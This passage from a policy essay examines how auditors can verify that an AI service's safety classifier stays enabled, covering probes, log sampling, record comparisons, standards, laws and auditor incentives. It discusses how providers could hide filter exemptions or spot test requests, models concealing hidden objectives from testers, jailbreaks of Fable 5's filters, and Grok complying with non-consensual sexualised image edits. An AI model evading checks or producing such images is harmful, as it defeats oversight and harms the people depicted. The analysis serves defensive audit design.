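Real customers could send the probes instead. If the classifier is off for a whole account, a dozen probes are usually enough to detect it. Two or more will get through about 92% of the time, compared with 2% if the classifier is on. But the auditor has to recruit a customer whose classifier is off. Suppose the firm has 60 customers and the auditor recruits 10 of them at random. If six customers have secret exemptions, the sample has a 68% chance of including at least one of them. If only one customer has an exemption, the chance is 17%, and the auditor would have to recruit 54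 of the 60 to raise it to 90%. A customer who asked for an exemption is also unlikely to volunteer.

Both approaches have practical problems. A firm with good monitoring would close an account that sends only questions about nerve agents. The auditor therefore needs permission in advance, preferably in the licence, without telling the firm which accounts are involved. Ordinary access can also be slow. *Dual Standards* reports that statements were entered by hand because the two chat websites could not be automated. Manual entry is tedious for 200 entries and would be impractical for 22,700.

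#### Unannounced timing

If the auditor always tests on the first Monday of the month, a manager can make sure the classifier is on that day. Testing at random times prevents this and also catches accidents that a fixed schedule would miss. A manager might also switch the classifier off at peak hours, so the auditor should send more probes when traffic is heavy, so that the share of probes sent while the classifier is off matches the share of requests affected.

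Year-round testing costs more than a single inspection. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends repeatedly probing models on political subjects, but calls this costly and complex across many topics, models, places and languages. A chemistry assistant is a narrower product, so the cost should be manageable, but the auditor still has to keep writing new probes as old ones become familiar.

These replies make deception harder and riskier but do not remove the basic limit. Cai and colleagues concluded in 2025 that no software-based method available to users could reliably catch a determined provider. API-TAIL, though more sensitive, offers no defense against a provider who can tell which requests are tests.

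### Is "the filter is enabled" a claim that tests can support?

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that governments already expect too much of tests like these. They accept that behavioural testing is often adequate for narrow claims that an auditor can break into checkable pieces, such as whether a model has a certain capability or stays within a stated limit on bias. But they deny that it can establish the absence of a hidden property, such as a secret objective or a tendency to deceive.

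Seth and Sankarapu argue that a model that conceals an objective during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had one. More tests of the same kind don't help, because both models pass them all. They call a safety claim *fragile* if independent parties can't reproduce the check, or if the evidence is the wrong kind for the conclusion. A fragile claim may still be true. To support claims that something is absent from a model, they would add evidence from inside it, including linear probes and experiments that alter parts of its computation.

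One objection to their proposal is that aviation and medicine also rely on testing, combined with structured safety arguments, and accept probabilities instead of proof. They reply that engineers understand how aircraft fail and that physics limits the conditions an aircraft can meet, whereas nobody can yet describe such limits for the most advanced AI models. Another objection is that evidence from inside a model may be just as fragile, since a measurement can be repeatable and still have little to do with safety. They consider this the strongest argument against their proposal and suggest a voluntary trial to test it. They also say they would revise their position if evaluators began to routinely catch hidden objectives before release from behaviour alone.

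Testing from outside can verify only part of the claim that a filter is enabled. Effect is a narrow claim, which an auditor can test by specifying which kinds of request the assistant must refuse, sending examples and counting the refusals. Coverage is harder to verify because it means that the classifier screened every request that wasn't exempt, with no secret exemptions anywhere. A firm that hides an exemption from the auditor leaves the same record as a firm that has none. Continuity is a similar claim about every hour of the year.

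Probes can still limit how large an accidental gap could be. If the assistant refuses 318 of 325 probes, almost exactly the baseline rate, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the classifier was off for no more than about 7% of the traffic the probes represent. This is useful evidence about coverage when the concern is a mistake, such as an engineer copying an old settings file, but the limit doesn't cover a customer with a secret exemption.

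A filter exemption at the chemistry firm is easier to uncover than a model's hidden objective would be. Nobody knows for certain where in a network of billions of numbers to look for an objective, or what it would look like. The exemption has to be somewhere in the firm's software, settings or account records, in a form that its own engineers can read. In that respect the filter is more like the aircraft, and an auditor needs only access to the firm's systems to check it, not advances in interpretability.

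Outside tests can support a certificate that the assistant refused 318 of 325 hazardous requests from 12 named types of account in July. Those results alone aren't enough to certify that the classifier was on for every customer that month, and an auditor who certifies it on that basis is relying on the firm's honesty for whatever the tests didn't show.

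## Inspecting settings, change records and logs

An auditor with inside access to the chemistry firm can look for secret exemptions directly and check the records to see whether the classifier ran, instead of inferring it from refusals. But the firm keeps most of those records, so the auditor has to compare them with sources the firm doesn't control.

### From the filter policy to the crash test

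The auditor first gets the filter policy and the list of current exemptions from both the developer and the firm. If the two lists differ, the firm may have promised a customer an exemption that the developer never approved.

Next, the auditor lists every route by which a request can reach the model. The firm's diagram might show a website and an API but leave out an overnight batch job, a demonstration server for the sales team, and a console that engineers use for debugging. The auditor can find these by listing every machine and access key that can call the model and asking what each one is for. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks auditors primarily need access to people, and that a million documents are as useless to them as none.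 An engineer may well tell the auditor about a debugging console that isn't in any document.

The auditor then reads the live settings on each route. The file in the firm's code store shows what the engineers meant to install, but a server may have loaded an older copy. The auditor should therefore read the classifier address, version and threshold from the running program on every server. If the firm has twelve servers and the blank address is on the three it added in month five, checking one server at random has a 75% chance of missing it.

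Anyone with the right permissions can change those settings after the auditor leaves. The people who can switch the classifier off include those who can edit its settings, install new code, send traffic to another server, or grant any of these powers to a colleague. The firm's policy requires two people to approve each change, but if the software lets one engineer make a change alone, the policy depends on that engineer choosing to follow it.

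To find unapproved changes, the auditor has to start from the installation records and match each change to an approval. Starting from the approval forms would miss any change that nobody approved. The auditor might find 14 changes to the filter between January and July but only 13 approvals. The change without an approval on file could be an emergency repair with missing paperwork or the copied settings file. The auditor can also apply all 14 changes to January's settings and compare the result with the live settings in July. A difference means somebody made a change outside the recorded process.

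Finally, the auditor has an engineer move customers off one server and stop its classifier, then sends that server a harmless question. Under the policy, the assistant should refuse if it gets no score within two seconds (*failing closed*). If it answers anyway (*failing open*), every past crash may have let unscreened requests through. The auditor should repeat the test with a slow classifier, a garbled reply and a blank classifier address, because the software may handle each differently. This is one of the most useful steps in the audit, because a broken classifier can't have caused an unnoticed gap in screening if the assistant failed closed all year.

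### What a log entry has to contain

The auditor next examines the logs. Many firms save each prompt and answer, but an article on the website of ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, calls this a transcript rather than an audit trail. An audit trail would also show which safeguards were in force at the time, whether a check ran, whether it blocked the response, and whether anything was bypassed.

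For the chemistry assistant, each log entry should contain the time, account, route and server; the classifier's version and threshold; the scores for the question and the draft answer; the action taken; and the reference number of any exemption. Recording the threshold in every entry lets the auditor see the day it rose from 0.50 to 0.80. Flag-only mode appears as an entry with a score of 0.91, the action "answered" and no exemption.

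A crash also needs a log entry, even though it produces no score. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, a draft international standard on AI logs, categorizes the events that should trigger an entry, with software errors as one example.

### How many records to sample

An auditor can run a simple query on all 96,000 of a month's log entries to find missing scores, high thresholds, or answers released despite a high score. Sampling is needed only for checks that take work on each record, such as rerunning the classifier on the stored text to see whether the logged score is genuine.

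Suppose a share *p* of requests bypassed the classifier and the firm invented scores for them. If the auditor picks *n* records at random, the chance that all of them are genuine is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have 95% confidence of seeing at least one bypass, the auditor sets that chance to 5% and solves for *n*:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

This gives 299 records if 1% of requests bypass the filter, and 2,995 if 0.1% do. As a rule of thumb, *n* is about 3 divided by *p*.

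An outside auditor needed 22,700 probes to find a 1% gap when the main model refused most of them by itself. The inside auditor needs far fewer records because an invented score is evidence on its own, whereas a probe that gets through may be an ordinary miss by the classifier.

Inside access also makes secret exemptions easier to find. If one of the firm's 60 customers has an exemption and sends a sixtieth of the traffic, a random sample of 299 records has a better than 99% chance of including at least one of its requests. For a customer with 40 requests a month, the chance is only 12%. Taking five records from each account requires about as many records and is certain to catch any account whose requests all bypass the classifier.

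If all 299 records in a random sample are genuine, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of logged requests bypassed the classifier. Up to 960 logged requests a month could still have bypassed it, and the sample doesn't cover requests that aren't in the log.

### Requests that never reached the log

If the classifier writes the log, requests on the servers with the blank address leave no entries, so an auditor can't sample them. Every record the auditor draws will show a proper score, whether the sample has 299 records or 50,000.

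To test whether the log is complete, the auditor has to start from records that exist whether or not the classifier ran. Suppose the July log has 96,000 requests, and the auditor compares it with three other sources.

| Source | Who else has a copy | July figure | Figure implied by the log | Possible innocent reasons for a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices | Customers | 104,000 questions | 96,000 questions | Stored answers to common questions |
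| Network records | Cloud provider | 5.2 GB sent to users | 4.8 GB | Web page images, repeated transmissions |
| Compute records | Cloud provider | 87 hours of chip time | 80 hours, at 3 seconds per answer | Longer answers, testing, restarts |

All three suggest that about 8,000 requests are missing. If a breakdown by server shows that the whole gap comes from the three new machines, the auditor has probably found the copied settings file.

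Compute records can't reveal a 1% gap if the average time per answer varies by 5% from month to month. Invoices are more exact but leave out free accounts. If the firm owns its hardware, it also keeps the network and compute records, so the customers' invoices are the main evidence outside its control.

Anthropic doesn't charge for a request to Fable 5 that the classifiers refuse before the model has produced any output, so an auditor who uses bills for a comparison would have to add those refusals back. Each refusal also includes the name of the classifier responsible. A customer who keeps the responses therefore has a separate record to compare with Anthropic's.

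A firm can make later deletions easier to spot by numbering each request on arrival, before any filter sees it, and sending the numbers to an append-only log. A missing number then shows that an entry is gone. This works only if the auditor's list of routes is complete, because a request that came in through the forgotten debugging console would never have received a number.

A complete log can still be false, because a firm can invent a filter score for every request and the number of entries will match the number of requests. Rerunning the filter on a sample of the logged requests catches this, but only if their text still exists.

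### Privacy and the evidence

Some customers don't allow the provider to keep or read their text. Under a zero-retention contract, the provider deletes prompts and answers once it has responded. With encrypted inference, text is readable only inside protected hardware, so even the provider's staff can't see it. A drug company has good reasons to want either arrangement, but both leave the auditor without readable text to rerun.

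Anthropic requires 30-day data retention for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so customers can't use either model with zero retention. The rule must have uses other than checking that Fable 5's classifiers ran, because it also applies to Mythos 5, which lacks them.

If the chemistry firm adopted the same rule, an auditor who came once a year could rerun the classifier on only about 8% of the year's traffic. Quarterly visits would cover about a third, and monthly visits nearly all of it. The provider would also hold the evidence, and an outside auditor would still need permission to read it.

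Another option is to keep only signed filter verdicts. Each would contain the time, classifier version, threshold, score, action and a hash of the text. The auditor could still count requests and check thresholds for the whole year, but could not rerun the classifier. That matters less if a protected enclave signs the verdicts, because the enclave's measurement is evidence that the approved classifier produced the scores. If the firm signs them, the signature only stops it from later changing what it reported.

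If a customer complains about an answer, the auditor can also use the hash to confirm that the customer's copy matches the record. Each hash should include a secret random value, because otherwise someone could guess a short question and check the guess against the hash.

The firm could also keep the text of a random 1% of requests, encrypted so that only the auditor can read it. That would be 960 texts a month, enough for a 95% chance of catching a fault that affects about 0.3% of traffic. Sampling would keep 99% of conversations private, but it would often miss rare harmful answers. If 20 of them got through in a month, the sample would have only an 18% chance of including any of them. Keeping every flagged conversation wouldn't help find these answers, because the classifier didn't flag them.

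For the chemistry firm, the best compromise is probably to keep signed verdicts for every request for the whole year and a random sample of texts for 30 days, with monthly visits from the auditor. The enclave or the auditor would have to choose the sample, since the firm could leave out requests it didn't want the auditor to see.

Auditors may not be allowed to look at the content that some filters screen for. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, explain that child sexual abuse material is illegal in most countries, and that under US law even AI developers generally can't access it directly, though they can match files against hashes supplied by reporting hotlines. An auditor of an image generator would need to work through a hotline or the police, or rely on hashes and verdicts.

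### Reports at a date and over a period

Accountants already have a standard way to report on a service company's controls, the SOC 2 examination. The auditor gives an opinion on controls relevant to security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls at one date, while a Type 2 report also covers how they operated over a period.

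METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 1)* (2025) shows how little assurance a Type 1 report gives. It covers the platform on which METR, a nonprofit, tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. The auditor, Insight Assurance, signed the report on December 16, 2025, but gave its opinion as of August 1. It concluded that the controls were suitably designed to meet METR's commitments "if its controls operated effectively as of that date", so the opinion doesn't cover whether they worked, even on August 1.

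A Type 1 report on the chemistry firm could be accurate even if the classifier had been off that day. A Type 2 report would have to state whether the control operated effectively throughout the period, so only a Type 2 report bears on the claim that a filter *remains* enabled. The US Department of Labor's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022) lists the auditor's tests and their results among the contents of a Type 2 report. Wolf & Company's *Type 1 vs. Type 2 SOC Reports* gives the usual period as 12 months, with a range of 6 to 18.

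Even a clean Type 2 report may not cover the classifier. The examined company chooses which categories to include and describes its own controls. METR's report, for example, covers only security. The chemistry firm could obtain a favorable opinion on its passwords and backups even if its description never mentioned a safety filter. A customer should look for the classifier in that description and then read the results of the tests on it.

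A SOC 2 report can also exclude suppliers, a method called a "carve-out". METR's auditor did not examine Amazon Web Services, which hosts the platform, and assumed that Amazon's controls worked. If the chemistry firm used a classifier hosted by the developer, the same method could leave the classifier unexamined.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 require

Two newer standards deal with AI specifically. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, and India's national standards body has issued an identical text as *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024). AIUC-1 is aimed at AI agents. The compliance website myctrl.tools reproduces its requirements, including *Implement real-time input filtering*, *Log model activity* and *Conduct pre-deployment testing*.

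| Subject | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety filter | Not among the listed controls | Real-time input filtering is optional |
| Changes | The organisation must control planned changes and review the effects of unintended ones | Testing and approval records are mandatory for changes that need formal review |
| Logs | A listed control calls for event logs at least while the system is in use | Mandatory |
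| Missing log entries | Not among the listed controls | Ways to detect them are supplemental |
| Failures | Guidance suggests a documented plan, such as returning to an earlier version | The filtering requirement doesn't cover a crashed filter |
| Timing | Internal audits at "planned intervals" | Every 12 months for filtering and logging |

An organisation doesn't have to use all of the controls that ISO/IEC 42001 lists, and it can design its own. But if the chemistry firm's plan for treating its risks includes the classifier, the standard requires the firm to implement it, monitor its effectiveness and consider corrective action if it falls short. Another firm could conform without any filter if it didn't identify a need for one in its risk assessment.

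AIUC-1 addresses safety filters more directly. Its optional input-filtering requirement covers moderation tools that act before a request reaches the model, with set thresholds and actions. In its paraphrase of the standard, the vendor LatticeFlow AI also lists safeguards against harmful outputs, so a certified company would still need some protection without an input filter. However, the typical evidence for input filtering is screenshots of settings. A screenshot shows the threshold on one server at one moment, and even an honest firm might take it from the wrong server.

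AIUC-1 also includes outside testing for harmful outputs, at least every three months according to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*. This testing is better evidence than a screenshot that the filters work. Neither standard lists a requirement that the firm show every request has a log entry, so an auditor would also have to compare the logs with invoices and network records.

Annual checks are also too infrequent for filters, which change often. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers* tell auditors to look for independent reviews at least every 12 months and after significant changes. Fable 5's filters changed at least three times in two months, so for a filter, reviews after significant changes matter more than annual ones.

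### Outside reviews of laboratories' safeguards

Most of the findings outsiders have published about leading laboratories' safeguards came from attacking those safeguards. For example, Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity filter, and the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks.

Attacks like these provide evidence that filters have an effect, but not of how much they cover. The kind of access reviewers have also limits what they can conclude. For example, the UK institute tested early checkpoints of Mythos 5, so its tests can't show how Anthropic configured the live service or what that service's logs contained.

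Outside evaluators may gain broader access under a September 2026 proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to place them inside AI companies. Krywko reports that those at Anthropic would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavorable. Details of a filter's settings could easily count as security-sensitive, so a published review might have to omit the evidence for its conclusion.

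Experts disagree about whether such evaluators should sample real conversations. Chiodo wants to observe a model when it doesn't appear to recognise that anyone is checking. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, objects that random sampling doesn't reveal new problems before they happen. His objection applies less to safety filters, because the auditor wants to know whether the filter ran last month.

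Transluce's own research gives auditors a reason to use live records. In August 2026, Transluce reported that leading models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI laboratory, although the effects were small on average. If an auditor's test questions sound like a researcher's, the main model might therefore refuse more often, and the auditor might not notice that the classifier was off. A log entry with no classifier score would show the problem regardless of the model's answer.

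## Who certifies, under what law, and with what incentives

An auditor with the right access could tell the chemistry firm's developer, regulator and customers a lot about the classifier. Whether they should believe the auditor depends on who appointed the auditor, who pays, and what happens to anyone who makes a false statement. Several laws and promises from 2026 address these questions for AI companies, but none requires a small deployer like the chemistry firm to have its filter audited.

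### Five regimes

Illinois has gone furthest. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the third state to regulate large AI developers, after California and New York, and the first to require them to hire an independent auditor every year. California followed in September with SB 813, which creates official recognition for expert auditors, and AB 1405, which requires auditors to register. The EU's AI Act covers developers of general-purpose models. The White House accord of September 29 is a voluntary statement signed by President Trump and executives of six companies: Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

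| Regime | Who is checked | Does it reach a deployer that didn't build the model? | Does it cover filters in live operation? | How often? | What follows a false statement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers with revenue above $500 million that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | No | Only if the developer's own safety framework promises them | Yearly from 2028 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
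| California SB 813 | Anyone who volunteers | Yes, if it volunteers | It can | No set interval | The auditor may lose its designation |
| California AB 1405 | The auditors | Only if another state law applies to the deployer | Depends on that other law | Depends on that other law | The state can strike the auditor off the register |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable | Rarely | Partly | The code sets intervals for reports, but not for filter audits | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
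| White House accord | The six signatories | No | Yes | No set interval | No penalty in the accord |

#### Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, and an auditor checks whether the developer did. The framework covers catastrophic risks, meaning single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. If a developer promises to screen every request for help with chemical weapons, the auditor can check whether it did so. If it promises only "appropriate safeguards", the auditor might find no deviation even if the classifier that screens requests was off at peak hours.

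The auditor is entitled to unredacted documents, but the developer may insist on review at its own offices and restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions could make it hard to rerun a classifier on sampled requests. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

The ban on false statements has an exception for those made reasonably and in good faith. A manager's honest statement might therefore be lawful even though the engineer left the classifier address blank, but a large developer could still be fined for breaking its own framework. Only the state's Attorney General can sue. The penalties apply to the developer, and the act sets none for an auditor who certifies something false.

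A filter gap also doesn't trigger the act's 72-hour reporting rule unless it leads to harm of a kind the act lists. The chemistry firm's stricter filter policy requires a report within 24 hours of finding any unauthorised gap.

The act could still reach the chemistry firm indirectly. If the model's developer is large enough and promises in its framework to check that licensees keep the classifier on, the yearly auditor would have to examine how well the developer carries out those checks.

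#### California

GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final law, which gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to write the criteria for "independent verification organizations". The agency must consider an auditor's competence "with respect to an AI system or model in operation", which is more relevant to checking a live filter than competence in testing before release. The law does not require anyone to hire one of these organizations.

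The law also gives companies little reason to volunteer. Under an early version, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), if someone sued over harm from a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the plaintiff showed otherwise. In the final version, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. This is better for victims, since a careless company can't rely on a certificate to avoid liability, but it removes much of the reward for getting one.

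Starting in 2029, AB 1405 bars unregistered auditors, but only from audits of controls that are "necessary for compliance with state law". It would not cover an audit of whether the chemistry firm kept a promise in a private licence, so the firm could hire an unregistered auditor for that.

The registered auditor's report must describe gaps in the evidence and anything within scope that the auditor didn't assess. This is useful for filter audits, because requests missing from the log may matter more than those in it. However, the report goes to the audited company, and the law doesn't require publication. According to the bill's history in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting one only during the audit.

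#### The European Union

The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Adding a system prompt and a search tool, as the chemistry firm did, falls far below that threshold.

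The act itself does not require outside evaluators, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* points out. However, developers can sign the code of practice to help show that they comply. Signatories commit to independent external evaluations of their riskiest models, with exceptions, and to giving outside evaluators access after release. The code lists input and output filtering among the possible safeguards, but tests on a model with few safeguards can't show whether the filters were running when customers used the deployed model.

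Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, and fine a developer for supplying misleading information. It could therefore have its experts check a developer's claims about a live filter. But the Commission decides whether to use this power, so a customer can't count on a check in any particular month.

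#### The White House accord

The accord comes closest to describing a filter audit. Its signatories promise to monitor their models "during training and deployment" and to have an outside auditor or evaluator assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). An internal team makes the same check, and a board committee receives both sets of findings.

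The promise has no deadline and does not include publication. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government has not appointed a common auditor and that there is no single testing method, so each company can choose its own auditor and decide what "as intended" means. Two signatories could both report a clean result even if one's auditor had examined every request and the other's had only read a settings file.

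### Embedded evaluators and a standards body

Dario Amodei has proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with "employee-like access" to "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments" (quoted in Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). Anthropic has committed to this and named the consulting firm Accenture as its first partner. Sam Altman has expressed interest in doing the same at OpenAI, which also supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives that would require embedded evaluators at the leading laboratories.

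People with an employee's access could inspect a live filter's settings, change records and logs. Amodei's wording is broad enough to cover filters on a released model, if the company has promised to run them. But neither his proposal nor the partnership announcement appears to require regular checks of those filters, and the bill concentrates on the development process. An embedded team could easily spend its time on the next model, where the risks are less familiar, and leave the current model's filters unchecked.

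Accenture has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to large companies. NPR found that the two companies' press releases didn't address this possible conflict of interest. An Accenture evaluator who discovered that a filter had been off for a month would be reporting bad news about a product that colleagues were recommending to clients.

Rubio-Licht relays a CNN report that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a separate idea, an industry standards body that would test advanced models before deployment. The talks grew out of a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who proposed something like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the US body that oversees stockbrokers. As reported, the new body would not check filters after release. FINRA's example could support a wider role, since it also inspects brokers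 already in business.

Miranda Bogen of the nonprofit Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers alone can't change companies' behaviour. Someone must also be responsible for telling affected outsiders about a failed check, and repairs must be mandatory. For filters, that means deciding in advance who will be told about a gap and how soon the service has to stop.

### Grok's image restrictions

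Regulators have already had to decide whether to believe a company that said it had turned a safety restriction on. In early January 2026, users of the social network X were using Grok, xAI's chatbot, to edit photographs of real women and children into sexualised images. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok within a day of each other, and the Philippines soon did too. Malaysia's communications regulator complained that X had relied mainly on users to report abuse.

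On January 14, X announced that the Grok account on its network would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing such as bikinis, even for paying subscribers. It also promised to block users from generating such images where they are illegal.

The Philippines, Malaysia and Indonesia had all restored access by February 1. The Philippine cybercrime agency cited a commitment to remove the image-editing tools that had caused concern. Malaysia's regulator cited confirmation that X had added safeguards. Indonesia's communications ministry relied on a letter from X listing the steps it had taken, and made the restoration conditional. The regulators relied mostly on the company's own assurances. They said they would keep monitoring, but none cited a certificate from an independent auditor when it lifted its block.

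The best-known check afterwards came from Reuters reporters, who in late January asked the Grok chatbot to make sexualised edits of photographs of themselves and colleagues, often adding that the person had not consented. It complied in 29 of 43 attempts. Grok's public account on X had become much more restrictive, so the promise about that account may have been accurate while another route to the same image generator remained open. The reporters were in the United States and Britain, so their results don't show what users in Jakarta or Manila could do.

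A useful certificate would have listed every route to the image generator and every country where the restriction applied. None of the US regimes in the table would have required such a certificate. Even the Illinois audit wouldn't normally cover a filter on sexualised images of real people, because those images don't fit the act's definition of catastrophic risk.

### Should the audited company choose the auditor?

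Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed a market for private regulators in 2023. Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, promotes a similar scheme. In both, as Scholl summarizes them in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the government decides which safety outcomes it wants and licenses independent verifiers. A developer can choose to be certified by a verifier in return for some protection from lawsuits. A verifier that fails to secure the required outcomes can lose its licence.

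Independent verifiers could update their tests as quickly as developers update their safety filters, and compete to find better tests, whereas legislators would probably take years to revise a statutory list of approved classifiers. Freedman also argues that independent verifiers would separate the facts about a system from political decisions about how to act on those facts.

Scholl, a policy analyst, objects that the verifiers would compete on speed and cost. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to grade packages of loans. If one agency would not give a package the top rating, the bank could go to a more lenient one. The agencies had government approval, as the verifiers would, but a strict agency lost business immediately, while any penalty for leniency came about a decade later and was never large enough to threaten the firm.

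He expects AI to be worse in one respect. The buyer of a building usually wants strict fire inspections because the buyer would suffer in a fire, but some buyers of AI might prefer a lenient verifier because other people would bear much of the harm. The chemistry assistant is a good example, since its customers dislike false alarms and would probably not be the victims of a nerve agent.

The US laws don't remove this pressure. Illinois and SB 813 forbid payment that depends on the result, and AB 1405 bans financial interests that would impair independence, but all three let the audited company pay the auditor. A strict rating agency on a flat fee would still have lost the job of rating the bank's next package of loans.

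Today's evaluators already have little bargaining power. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with the Astra model before release, but it got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. METR, which says it takes no payment from AI companies, has acknowledged that its access to unreleased models and free computing power give it a reason to stay on cordial terms with them. An evaluator that charged no fee would still depend on the company if the company could refuse it access.

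### Possible remedies

**Auditor liability** gives the auditor a financial reason not to issue a false certificate. Suppose the chemistry firm brings its auditor $50,000 a year in profit and is likely to stay for five years, so losing it would cost the auditor $250,000. If a false certificate has a 5% chance of being discovered, the penalty has to exceed $5 million to outweigh that loss. Scholl cites a fine of $745,000 for accountants of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. A fine of that size would deter the chemistry firm's auditor only if the chance of discovery were at least about one in three.

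Penalties large enough to deter false certification could also drive out small auditors. Freedman told NPR that the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide. It would make sense to hold auditors liable for certifying something they knew was false or never checked, but not for every fault that a reasonable sample missed. Insurance could cover honest mistakes.

**Assignment by a regulator** directly addresses Scholl's objection, because the firm could no longer shop for a lenient auditor. Suppose one of ten qualified auditors is lenient. A firm that can choose will eventually find that auditor, but a firm assigned an auditor at random has only a 10% chance of getting the lenient one each year.

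Scholl points out that random assignment would also destroy the competition that is supposed to improve the science of measuring AI safety. This is a serious drawback for research on hidden objectives or new capabilities, but it matters less for checking a filter, where much of the work is comparing logs with invoices and rerunning a classifier on a sample. The regulator could assign auditors to this routine work at a set fee and let auditors compete for the research.

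No regulator chooses the auditor for the chemistry firm, so the developer could choose one under the licence and bill the firm. That is better than letting the firm choose, but the developer earns money from the licence and may not want to lose the firm as a customer. It would be better still for an industry body or the customers' insurers to keep a list of auditors and draw one at random.

Under **rotation**, a lenient auditor has to expect a successor who will look at the same evidence. The signed verdicts that the chemistry firm keeps for a year would let the new auditor repeat part of the previous audit. If the auditor is drawn at random each year, the chance of getting the one lenient auditor three times in a row is 0.1%. But each new auditor has to learn the system from scratch, and may not know about the debugging console that the last one took weeks to find. Changing auditors every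 two or three years, with a compulsory handover of working papers, seems a reasonable compromise.

Published methods let outsiders compare certificates. The auditor should publish its sample sizes, how it counts refusals and what result triggers an alarm, but keep its test questions secret until it has replaced them. California's register will help, because auditors must submit their standard procedures for publication, with trade secrets redacted. Auditors could also publish how many certificates they refused or withdrew, since a firm that had approved all 80 of its clients would deserve a closer look.

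Of these, assignment would probably help the most, because it changes who the auditor has to please. Liability and rotation depend on someone later discovering the false certificate. Published methods make false certificates easier to discover, but do little by themselves if customers would rather not know.

### A certificate for the chemistry assistant

A certificate should make clear which requests it covers. It should list the period, routes, filter versions and exemptions, and include evidence for each part of the claim. It should also list the conditions under which the auditor will withdraw it, because a customer might otherwise keep relying on it after the facts have changed.

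This draft assumes that the auditor visited monthly but found the copied settings file only at the end of July, when a full comparison of the log with invoices and network records revealed the missing requests. All the details are invented.

| Item | Certificate text |
|---|---|
| Service | The chemistry assistant on the firm's website, API and overnight batch service, running on 12 servers. The evaluators' separate server is outside the scope. |
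| Period | January 1 to July 31. This certificate gives no assurance about any later date. |
| Standard | The filter policy agreed by the firm and the developer, in force since January 1. |
| Appointment | An industry panel drew the auditor at random. The firm paid a fixed fee in advance. The auditor has no other business with the firm or the developer. |
| Conclusion | The firm complied with the policy in all material respects, except for the gap described below. |
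| Gap | From May 12 to July 31, three servers answered requests without the classifier, because a settings file had no address for it. This affected about 21,000 of 693,000 requests (3%). The firm kept no text from them, so the auditor cannot say whether any were hazardous. |
| Filter versions | Version 7 until June 16 and version 8 from that date, with a threshold of 0.50. The developer approved version 8 under delegated authority, and the auditor completed its own review on June 19. An annex lists the hashes. |
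| Exemptions | The developer exempted two accounts from blocking, for 60 and 90 days. The classifier still scored their 2,600 requests. The auditor found no other exemptions. |
| Identity | The auditor read the live settings on every server and found 14 changes to the filter, of which 13 had approvals. The other one caused the gap. |
| Execution | The auditor reran the classifier on 2,100 logged requests chosen at random. Every logged score was genuine. |
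| Coverage and continuity | The auditor compared the log with customer invoices and the cloud provider's network records for all seven months. These comparisons could miss a gap smaller than about 1% of requests. |
| Effect | In monthly tests, the service refused between 191 and 199 of 200 hazardous requests. The policy requires 180. |
| Withdrawal | The auditor will withdraw this certificate if it learns that the firm supplied false records, concealed an exemption or left a route off its list. It will notify the developer, the regulator and every customer within one business day. |
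| Status | The auditor's public page shows whether this certificate still stands, and the date and result of the latest monthly test. |
| Signature | The lead auditor, by name, with the date. |

The service passed the effect tests every month, including the months when three servers had no classifier, so a certificate based only on those tests would have shown no problems.

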